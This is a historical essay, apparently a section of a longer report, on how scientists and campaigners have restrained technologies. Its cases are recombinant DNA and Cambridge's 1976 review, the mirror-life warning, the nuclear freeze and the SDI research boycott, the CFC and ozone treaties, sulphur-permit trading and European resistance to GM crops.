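| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

The two kinds of containment were meant to back each other up. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria. If all of it escaped at EK2, with a survival rate of one in 100 million, about 10,000 bacteria might survive, so the weakened strain was not enough by itself.

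### Cambridge holds its own review

Some biologists thought the wrong people were making these decisions. Science for the People, a left-wing group that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War, sent an open letter to the Asilomar meeting. The group argued that scientists who wanted to do the work could not regulate it wisely, just as the tobacco industry could not be trusted to limit cigarettes. It wanted the people at risk, such as technicians and students, to have a say.

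The dispute became local when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two members of its own biology faculty, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed it, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. The city manager appointed a review panel of eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business.

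The panel heard scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. P3 work would have to use the weakened EK2 bacteria, and a city committee would oversee the laboratories. The council made these rules law in February and applied them to private companies too, which the federal guidelines did not cover.

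Opponents failed to keep the research out of the city, but those who had wanted outsiders to judge the risk got that review. Many scientists who had dreaded the panel accepted its conclusions. The panel showed that people without scientific training could understand the dispute well enough to write workable rules in about six months.

### Did the scientists regulate themselves to avoid the law?

Critics charged that Asilomar had let scientists keep control of their own work and head off legislation. Events in 1977 give this some support. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission. Scientists and universities lobbied hard against them, citing new evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew his support that autumn, and Congress passed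 none of them. The National Library of Medicine says that no federal, state or local controls became law in the 1970s, but Cambridge passed an ordinance, and state and local laws followed elsewhere.

Some of the signatories also had money at stake, though participants at Asilomar barely discussed commerce. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use it.

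The charge fits the 1974 letter much less well. Few legislators had heard of recombinant DNA before the letter appeared, and by publicising the danger, the signatories drew the public interest that later led to the bills. They also delayed their own experiments. Berg and his colleagues seem to have been sincerely worried in 1974, but by 1977 many scientists had become less worried about the risk and more worried about Congress.

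Defenders of self-regulation reply that it won compliance faster than any law could have. The moratorium took effect as soon as the letter appeared, while Congress had still passed no law three years later. But NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its grants, so the rules were less voluntary than they looked. Even so, in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a plasmid before NIH had certified it, and then destroyed the results.

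NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience suggested the dangers were small. This does not show that the moratorium was a mistake, since nobody knew in 1974 how large the dangers were, and the pause was short. Berg thought the early caution had helped the technology succeed. The wider questions about ownership and public consent returned with genetically modified crops.

### Scientists against mirror life

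The recent campaign against mirror life is closer to outright refusal. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

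In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create them without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. Another, John Glass, builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. He said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life would be a terrible idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

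Their refusal could matter more than one physicist's departure from Los Alamos. Few laboratories have the skills to attempt a mirror bacterium, and several of the people with those skills signed the warning. If they all decline, an ambitious newcomer will struggle to find collaborators or money. They are also giving up less than Berg's group did, because nobody can build the organism yet and most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which do not require a living cell. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. By then many more people may have the skills, including some who disagree with the warning.

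The warning spread quickly among scientists. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in the journal of France's national research agency, CNRS, reports that the international scientific community has taken up the subject. Researchers discussed it in February 2025 at an Asilomar meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Berg's conference, and in Paris that June. Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) reports that some of them want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research. But in November 2026, Glickstein and colleagues still described the policy discussion as emerging.

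The main difficulty is deciding which work should stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. To produce them cheaply, chemists would like mirror versions of the machinery cells use to make proteins, but anyone trying to build a mirror bacterium would need the same machinery. A ban on the finished organism would allow useful research to continue, but it might take effect only when the last steps had become easy. An earlier limit would be safer, but chemists would have to give up work they can already do and have good reasons to pursue.

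## The nuclear freeze and the boycott of Star Wars research, 1980 to 1991

The mass movement against nuclear weapons faded after the 1963 test ban, and the ABM Treaty left both superpowers free to keep adding warheads. Relations between them worsened at the end of the 1970s. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the Senate never approved a second treaty limiting missiles, and President Jimmy Carter pressed for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads.

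Several peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons on its own. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, thought this was the wrong demand. In December 1979 she told a meeting of activists that most Americans would agree with them if the Soviet Union had to stop as well. She then wrote a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three peace groups published in April 1980. It asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because the two arsenals were roughly equal, a freeze would leave neither side behind, and reductions could come later.

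According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg and a fellow activist planned to win over peace groups first, then large organisations and the wider public, and only then to enter electoral politics. But supporters in western Massachusetts went ahead and put a freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and 59 of 62 towns voted for it. Ronald Reagan, who promised a military build-up, won the presidency the same day, yet the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities he carried there. The organisers wanted to keep such voters, so they turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St Louis.

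Reagan's officials talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war, which helped the freeze campaign gain supporters. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied for a freeze in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. Voters in ten states considered the proposal that autumn and approved it in nine. About a third of the American electorate could vote on it. In five polls taken in 1983, an average of 72 per cent supported a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

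The campaign had broad support but little influence over politicians. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the Californian campaign spent about $2 million on advertising and won by only 52 per cent to 48. One activist complained that the money had not built a network able to produce a hundred letters to Congress at short notice. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was non-binding and left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. The following week Congress voted to fund the MX missile, and that autumn the Senate rejected the resolution. The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a central issue, and Reagan won 49 states. The two governments never negotiated a freeze, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, the group that had campaigned against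 nuclear testing thirty years earlier.

### What worried the White House

The administration took the movement more seriously in private than it admitted. Maar found memos about the freeze at the Reagan Library. In one from April 1982, the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Another aide, Red Cavaney, warned on 16 April that the movement would be very hard to neutralise completely, and advised against mocking its supporters, whose beliefs might rest on moral conviction. A third, James Cicconi, thought the White House had to adopt the language of a freeze to "win the propaganda battle".

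Reagan said on the radio on 17 April that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters against nuclear war that he was with them. The speech followed the same approach as Cavaney's memo, but came so soon after it that the memo probably wasn't the cause. Reagan kept using the line, and in 1985 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, put it in a joint statement.

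He was less conciliatory towards the campaign itself. Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, led a group from the Defence Department, the CIA and other agencies that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate it. An FBI report released the following March found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled the movement.

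These records are good evidence of fear, but most of the memos concern what to say and very few concern which weapons to build. The campaign's clearest link to an actual programme is to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space, which the campaign would not have wanted and critics called Star Wars. In July 1982 Edward Teller, who had fought the test ban in the 1950s, recommended missile defence technology to Reagan as "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Reagan announced what became SDI in March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze. Maar argues that it took away the movement's momentum by offering frightened voters an alternative to the freeze. The freeze did not create SDI, since Reagan had his own reasons for liking the idea, but it gave his allies another reason to want it.

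### Explaining the 1987 missile treaty

The main arms agreement of Reagan's presidency began with a dispute over missiles in Europe. In 1979 the NATO allies decided to put American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe to counter new Soviet SS-20 missiles, and to offer talks at the same time. Huge protests followed. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its existing ones.

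Protest clearly influenced this offer. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner quotes Reagan's recollection that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. But several of those involved said that the administration chose the zero option because it expected Moscow to refuse, which would justify deploying the missiles. Richard Perle, an aide to Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger, remembered that Weinberger was wary of it at first because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". The Soviets refused, and the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983.

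Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, eventually accepted. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed about 2,700 of them.

Wittner gives most of the credit to the protesters. Other historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, put more weight on Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar objects that Reagan left nuclear policy largely to advisers who detested arms control, and argues that fear of a backlash at home forced the administration to change course.

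A remark Reagan made to his Secretary of State, George Shultz, in the autumn of 1983 supports both views. "If things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," he said, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He was talking about political pressure, but his idea went far beyond anything that pressure required, and it horrified Shultz and other officials. That autumn he also wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed".

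The timing suggests that Reagan's convictions mattered more as the freeze movement faded. When he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, the campaign was in decline and he could not run for president again, yet the two men discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to keep SDI tests out of space for ten years and Reagan refused.

Gorbachev broke the deadlock in February 1987 by dropping that condition for medium-range missiles. His scientific advisers Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, both physicists, had helped to make this easier by arguing that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence with much cheaper countermeasures and did not need to copy it. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, said much the same at a Moscow conference that month. He called SDI "a Maginot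 Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

Gorbachev told an American newspaper in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of scientists' and antiwar movements. He had reason to flatter Western readers, but he had often met the movements' leaders and did several things they had urged. He also had an economic motive to limit the arms race, because the Soviet economy could not easily bear its cost.

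*When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) divides the credit among Gorbachev, Reagan and the protesters in Europe and America. For the INF Treaty, the European protests probably mattered more than the American freeze movement, because they led to the zero option proposal. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the American missiles out of Europe but left the Soviet SS-20s in place. Supporters of the American deployment say it gave Moscow a reason to bargain. If they are right, the treaty depended partly on the protesters failing to stop the deployment.

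The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, citing Russian tests of a banned missile. A 1991 treaty limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, and later agreements set lower limits. The two countries had about 60,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds in 1986 and about 8,000 in 2018. The last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

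Freeze campaigners had also called for an end to nuclear testing, and Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on his own in August 1985. Reagan would not join him. The two countries had never agreed on how to detect secret underground tests.

*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three participants, describes how scientists outside the American government got around that dispute. In October 1985 Velikhov, by then a close adviser to Gorbachev, suggested that scientists set up monitoring without waiting for governments. At a workshop in Moscow the next May, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed placing seismometers around the main test site in each country. Velikhov consulted his government over a weekend and signed an agreement.

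According to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. On 9 July 1986, American and Soviet seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated the same day, formally supported the project. It also ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from a station, so Soviet leaders plainly saw publicity value in it. Cochran nevertheless thought that Velikhov and a colleague had taken a considerable political risk in seeking approval, because the Soviet Union had never let foreigners monitor its nuclear weapons activities.

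Both governments restricted the scientists' work. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the team switch off the stations around the time of each explosion. The Reagan administration barred Soviet seismologists from visiting the planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. The Soviet side refused, and its seismologists did not get to Nevada until 1988.

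The project still impressed Congress. In August 1986 the House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and his co-authors credit the Soviet display of openness for much of that vote, but it took another six years to win enough support in the Senate. President George H. W. Bush signed a testing moratorium into law in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban had exaggerated the uncertainties in seismic monitoring because they wanted testing to continue. That would help explain the delay, since better monitoring could answer their objection without changing their wish to keep testing. Only North Korea has carried out a confirmed nuclear test since 1998.

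### Why refuse the money?

Many American physicists thought SDI would not work and would restart the arms race that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent. In the spring of 1985 the programme's managers began recruiting university researchers, and they soon announced that they had received about 3,000 inquiries. James Ionson, who ran the university programme, told researchers that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous. Paul Gray, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responded, "This university will not be so used," according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reports that Ionson later called it "absolute garbage" to suggest that the programme had been partly a way to win support on campuses.

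Two young physicists at Cornell University, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, started a petition, as did John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois, and the two groups merged their texts. In the version published by the American Physical Society, the signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They said that taking part would lend their institutions' names to "a program of dubious scientific validity", and that they hoped to persuade the public and Congress not to support the program.

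If enough respected physicists publicly refused SDI money, officials could no longer tell Congress that the scientific community supported the programme. This could work even if SDI never ran out of scientists. Plenty of researchers wanted the money, so by the usual replaceability argument one physicist's refusal would change very little, but an obscure contractor could not easily replace the reputation of a leading physics department. Kogut hoped the boycott would slow the programme's growth and give Congress time to reconsider, and he expected Congress would then abandon it.

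Nearly 7,000 people had signed the pledge by October 1986. About 3,800 were faculty members and senior researchers, and most of the rest were graduate students. The signers included 15 Nobel laureates. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that majorities had signed in 59 departments that the organisers defined as physics research departments. By the organisers' count, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's \`star wars'*, nearly 60 per cent of the combined faculty in 20 of the highest-ranked American departments signed. A similar British pledge went to at least 30 science departments, where 545 of 1,051 scientists signed it.

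It is hard to know how much money these people gave up. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, an ethics discussion based on the case, asks whether scientists mislead the public by renouncing funds they would never have sought. A new graduate student on a civilian grant, for example, lost nothing by signing. But an organiser at Princeton, where 42 of 56 physicists signed, thought that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. *Interface with the Public* also points out that anyone who only wanted to avoid the money could have done so silently. Signers made their promise public to influence Congress.

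Scientists at government and industrial laboratories seldom controlled where their funding came from, so for some of them, signing the pledge would in effect have meant promising to resign. About a dozen prominent scientists therefore wrote a different letter for them to sign, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. By October 1986, more than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff had signed it.

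### Who did the work

SDI officials did not expect the boycott to stop them. By August 1985 academics had submitted nearly 2,000 applications, and one official told The Christian Science Monitor that his office did not "get excited by two or three universities" that disliked the programme. In 1986 Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed the boycott pledge and that very little SDI research was basic research.

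His judgement about the engineers fits the evidence from Cornell, where the boycott began. The head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts, and one Cornell engineer used SDI money for his research on growing semiconductor crystals. In Britain, companies and laboratories had received £25.7 million in SDI contracts by late 1986 despite the pledge. The refusers were mostly university physicists, but the programme depended more on engineers and weapons laboratories.

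The pledge was also more restrictive than most physicists wanted. A polling firm hired by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They opposed deploying an SDI system by 62 per cent to 23, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 per cent to 21. The letter from the laboratories, with its request for a smaller research programme, was closer to these views than the boycott was.

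### Pressure on colleagues

Jack Ruina, who had warned Soviet scientists in Moscow in 1967 about the arms race, was deeply concerned about SDI but disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that scientists should be very cautious about pressing colleagues over what research to do and whose money to take. Academics rely on one another to judge the quality of their work. He thought that if they also judged which political causes were just, they would damage an already fragile enterprise.

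The signers argued that taking SDI money was itself a political act. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, said in 1985 that every application would convey an "implicit scientific endorsement" to Congress, whatever disclaimers came with it. Ionson's remarks about prestige support his claim. The campaign did not force anyone to refuse the money. Some opponents at Cornell wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but gave up the idea, and the university's vice-president for research saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do it.

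Ruina's objection applies even without a ban, because a young researcher might fear the disapproval of the senior colleagues who decide promotions. But SDI's opponents faced pressure too. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that he did not want the department to fund even basic research by people who were outspoken against its aims.

Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, refused to sign a separate statement against SDI because he thought it dishonest to use his scientific reputation to take a position on research he had not studied.

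### The 1987 study and the budget

The American Physical Society set up a study that could meet Penzias's objection. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs led a panel on directed-energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams meant to destroy missiles in flight. The panel included scientists from weapons laboratories and had access to secret work, so officials could not easily dismiss it as uninformed. It reported in 1987 that all the candidate weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. It estimated that it would take ten years or more of intensive research just to decide whether they could work.

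Insiders had already given Congress some reason to doubt SDI. Aides to three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people working on the program for a 1986 report, which found nothing to justify official claims of "genuine breakthroughs", according to the journalist William Sweet. The boycotters could not supply such information because they had stayed out of the program.

Congress slowed SDI's growth but never cancelled it. The Defence Department was due to spend $2.7 billion on the research in 1986, and Reagan asked to double that for 1987. Congress regularly gave him less than he wanted, and by the end of the decade the programme received $3 billion to $4 billion a year. This slower growth was roughly the first half of what Kogut had hoped for. The boycott may have helped by making it harder to claim that scientists were united behind SDI, but Congress was also worried about the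 budget deficit and the ABM Treaty, and no vote has been traced to the pledge. Bush let Reagan's version of the programme fade as the Cold War ended. Research on missile defence continued, and in 2025 President Donald Trump revived the idea of a national shield, partly based in space, under the name Golden Dome.

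## Ozone, acid rain and modified crops, 1974 to 2004

Unlike SDI, whose only customer was the American government, a company that sells hair spray has millions of customers, any of whom can buy something else. Environmental campaigners used that weakness against two profitable products, the gases in spray cans and genetically modified crops. The campaign against acid rain owed more to people who negotiated with the White House.

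### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap gases that do not burn and are barely toxic. By the 1970s manufacturers were using them to cool refrigerators, blow foam and push deodorant out of cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that the released gas probably drifts unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, then loses that atom in a second reaction and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

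*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity, promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research.

In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would drop CFCs. The company, now SC Johnson, says an industry executive had urged it to wait for a longer study and not act on "emotion". Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month. The Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for a federal ban, but the commission refused in July for lack of evidence, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. The commission granted the petition after the National Academy of Sciences backed the theory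 that CFCs deplete ozone in 1976.

American aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). Annual emissions had therefore fallen by about two fifths before the federal ban took effect in October 1978. Shoppers were not solely responsible for the drop, because companies could see the ban coming and could easily switch to another propellant or a pump. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) notes that the technical barriers were low. But most European governments had the same science and substitutes, and they still let companies sell CFC sprays. American public pressure probably accounts for part of that difference.

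The campaign then stalled. Shoppers could easily give up spray cans but not refrigerator coolant. By the time EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, public interest had faded. The Reagan administration was unsympathetic, and new National Academy reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to 2 to 4 per cent. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes after spending about $70 million on it.

### DuPont changes its position

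In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica thinned drastically each spring, which nobody had predicted. Researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause, but the idea of a hole alarmed people far more than a gradual decline had. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran computer models with CFC production rising, as it was by then, and found significant ozone losses in almost every case. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit, which broke the industry's united opposition.

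DuPont said it had earlier believed there was time for research, because the theory predicted only gradual ozone loss and world CFC production was not growing. Maxwell and Briscoe gave more weight to DuPont's financial motives. The American aerosol ban had left producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them, in Europe as well as at home. The consumers who turned against spray cans in 1975 had therefore made it cheaper for DuPont to give up its whole CFC business later.

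Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to cut production of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). DuPont still resisted going further. *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman defended its position to senators. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had already thinned by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The panel's findings best explain the date, but DuPont's plan to sell substitutes helps explain how the company could decide so quickly.

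### Dividing the credit for the ozone treaty

Everyone else's work depended on scientists, because nobody can see the ozone layer thinning. Some of these scientists were insiders. McFarland was the only industry member of the 1988 panel, and he and Steed recommended cutting production as soon as the panel reported. Experts at EPA and the State Department pushed their own government towards a stricter treaty.

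Campaigners had the most influence in the 1970s. They may have had influence again in Britain, where Friends of the Earth organised a boycott of CFC products and the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. The evidence that they influenced the terms agreed in Montreal is weaker.

The negotiators produced a treaty that governments could tighten. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund for developing countries, whose consumption was small but growing fast. Falkner argues that companies' technical choices drove much of this tightening, because governments could ban only the chemicals that industry had learned to replace. Companies that used CFCs sometimes moved faster than those that made them. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or redesigned their products to need no cleaning, before DuPont could sell them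 a new solvent.

The treaty also suited the United States, the most powerful government at the talks. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) gives figures suggesting that the country would have gained about $3.5 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion, by preventing millions of deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country had carried out the treaty. A country that limits its weapons unilaterally can rarely expect a similar gain.

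Every country has since ratified the protocol. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives expected recovery dates of about 2066 for the Antarctic and 2040 for most of the world. The hole's size in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and says it would have been larger still without the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals.

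### Trading sulphur permits

Households could choose their deodorant but not their power station, so campaigners against acid rain had to persuade the government to act. Coal-burning plants release sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and falls in rain and snow. By the 1980s, acid rain had damaged lakes in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Congress considered many bills during the decade and passed none, largely because the states that mined or burned high-sulphur coal would have paid most of the cost.

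The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group that employed economists as well as lawyers, proposed a way around this. The government would set a firm national limit on sulphur emissions and let companies decide among themselves who would make the cuts. EDF staff helped White House officials draft the plan in 1989, and it became part of the Clean Air Act Amendments that President George H. W. Bush signed in November 1990.

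The law divided the national limit into allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. Plants received most of them free, in proportion to their past fuel use. They had to measure their emissions continuously and hand in one allowance for every ton. A plant could sell or save any allowances it did not need.

An invented example shows why this is cheaper. Plants A and B each emit 10,000 tons a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 20,000 to 12,000. A can cut its emissions for $200 a ton by buying cleaner coal. B would need new equipment, which would cost $800 per ton cut. If each plant has to cut 4,000 tons, A pays $0.8 million and B pays $3.2 million, for a total of $4 million.

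Suppose that each plant gets 6,000 allowances and can trade them. A cuts 8,000 tons for $1.6 million, emits 2,000 and sells its 4,000 spare allowances to B for $500 each. B pays $2 million and keeps emitting 10,000 tons. Total emissions are still 12,000 tons, but the cuts cost $1.6 million instead of $4 million, and each plant is $1.2 million better off than under the uniform rule. The government can use the saving to require larger cuts. For the original $4 million, A could eliminate all its emissions and B could cut 2,500 tons, a total cut of 12,500 tons instead of 8,000.

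American power plants emitted about 17.3 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1980, 15.7 million in 1990 and 10.3 million in 2004. By 2007 emissions were below the limit set for 2010. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper in the Midwest, so some plants would have switched to it even without emissions trading.

Some acid rain law was probably coming too. Bush had campaigned on the environment, and in 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, which suffered from acid rain, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. EDF's influence is clearest in the law's design, which lowered the cost of cutting emissions and so also made a deep cut easier for Bush to accept.

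Many environmentalists called the allowances a licence to pollute. The former senator Eugene McCarthy compared the scheme to the medieval church's sale of indulgences, and the philosopher Michael Sandel later argued that buying the right to pollute removes the stigma that polluting should carry. The older rules also let plants pollute up to a limit, without paying, so this objection applies to almost any rule short of a ban. It has more force against the decision to give the allowances away, since plants that had burned the most coal received a valuable asset.

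Others worried about where the pollution would fall. In the example, people living downwind of plant B get no relief. New York passed a law in 2000 to discourage its power companies from selling allowances to plants upwind, but a federal court struck it down. In practice, many of the largest cuts came at big Midwestern plants, where they were cheapest and which also sent the most acid towards New York.

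### How European campaigners stopped modified crops

The gene-splicing rules of the 1970s covered laboratory work. By 1996 American farmers were growing genetically modified (GM) soya that could survive weedkiller, and European food companies were using the imported beans in processed foods without labelling them. That March the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. This badly damaged trust in official statements about food, although the disease had nothing to do with GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

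Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food targeted supermarkets, and Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets to shoppers. In March 1998 the British chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. The chains gave up little, because conventional soya was available and GM soya offered shoppers no obvious benefit. The companies that made GM seeds could not switch in the same way, but they needed retailers to sell the food.

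Other activists destroyed the crops. O'Brien, in *If You Plant It, They Will Come*, counts 50 such actions in Britain, most of them covert. In about a third, people entered the fields openly, often in decontamination suits, to make a public argument. A jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage in 2000. The raids made research more expensive. Extra security for one wheat trial cost £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could not sell.

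In New Zealand, as in Britain, protest helped keep GM crops out of large-scale commercial farming. New Zealand had few field trials, and O'Brien found no crop destruction there. Crop destruction was therefore probably not essential to the British result.

National governments turned this opposition into policy. The European Union approved crops for the whole bloc, but it needed its members' support. From 1997 several members banned crops the EU had already approved, and Green parties joined the governments of France and Germany. The EU approved a modified crop in October 1998 and then no more for several years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed this halt, so people called it a de facto moratorium. After the new rules came into force, the European Commission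 ended the moratorium in May 2004 by allowing imports of a modified sweetcorn.

European campaigners against GM crops got most of what they wanted, and their gains have lasted. European farmers grow about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, which most shoppers never see.

### Why American policy hardly moved

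The Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that most genetically modified foods needed no special approval or label, and it kept to that policy. Federal agencies made the decisions, so American campaigners had no counterpart to the friendly Danish and Greek governments, which could hold up approvals in Europe. By 2004 about 85 per cent of American soya was genetically modified.

American companies were easier to influence than American regulators. McDonald's and other buyers rejected Monsanto's modified potatoes, and Monsanto stopped selling them in 2001. In 2004 it shelved a modified wheat, partly because farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. The United States challenged the European moratorium at the World Trade Organization. The WTO ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had broken trade rules, but European farmers still planted very few modified crops.

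### Success and being right

A campaign can stop a technology even when the evidence does not support its warnings. The European campaign against GM food succeeded in this way, at least with its central claim about health. In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed the research and found no evidence that approved GM foods were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

The environmental evidence was more mixed. In large British farm trials reported in 2003, fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, while fields of modified maize had more. The differences came from the weedkillers farmers used on each crop, so they are a reason to regulate particular crops and chemicals rather than to reject all genetic modification.

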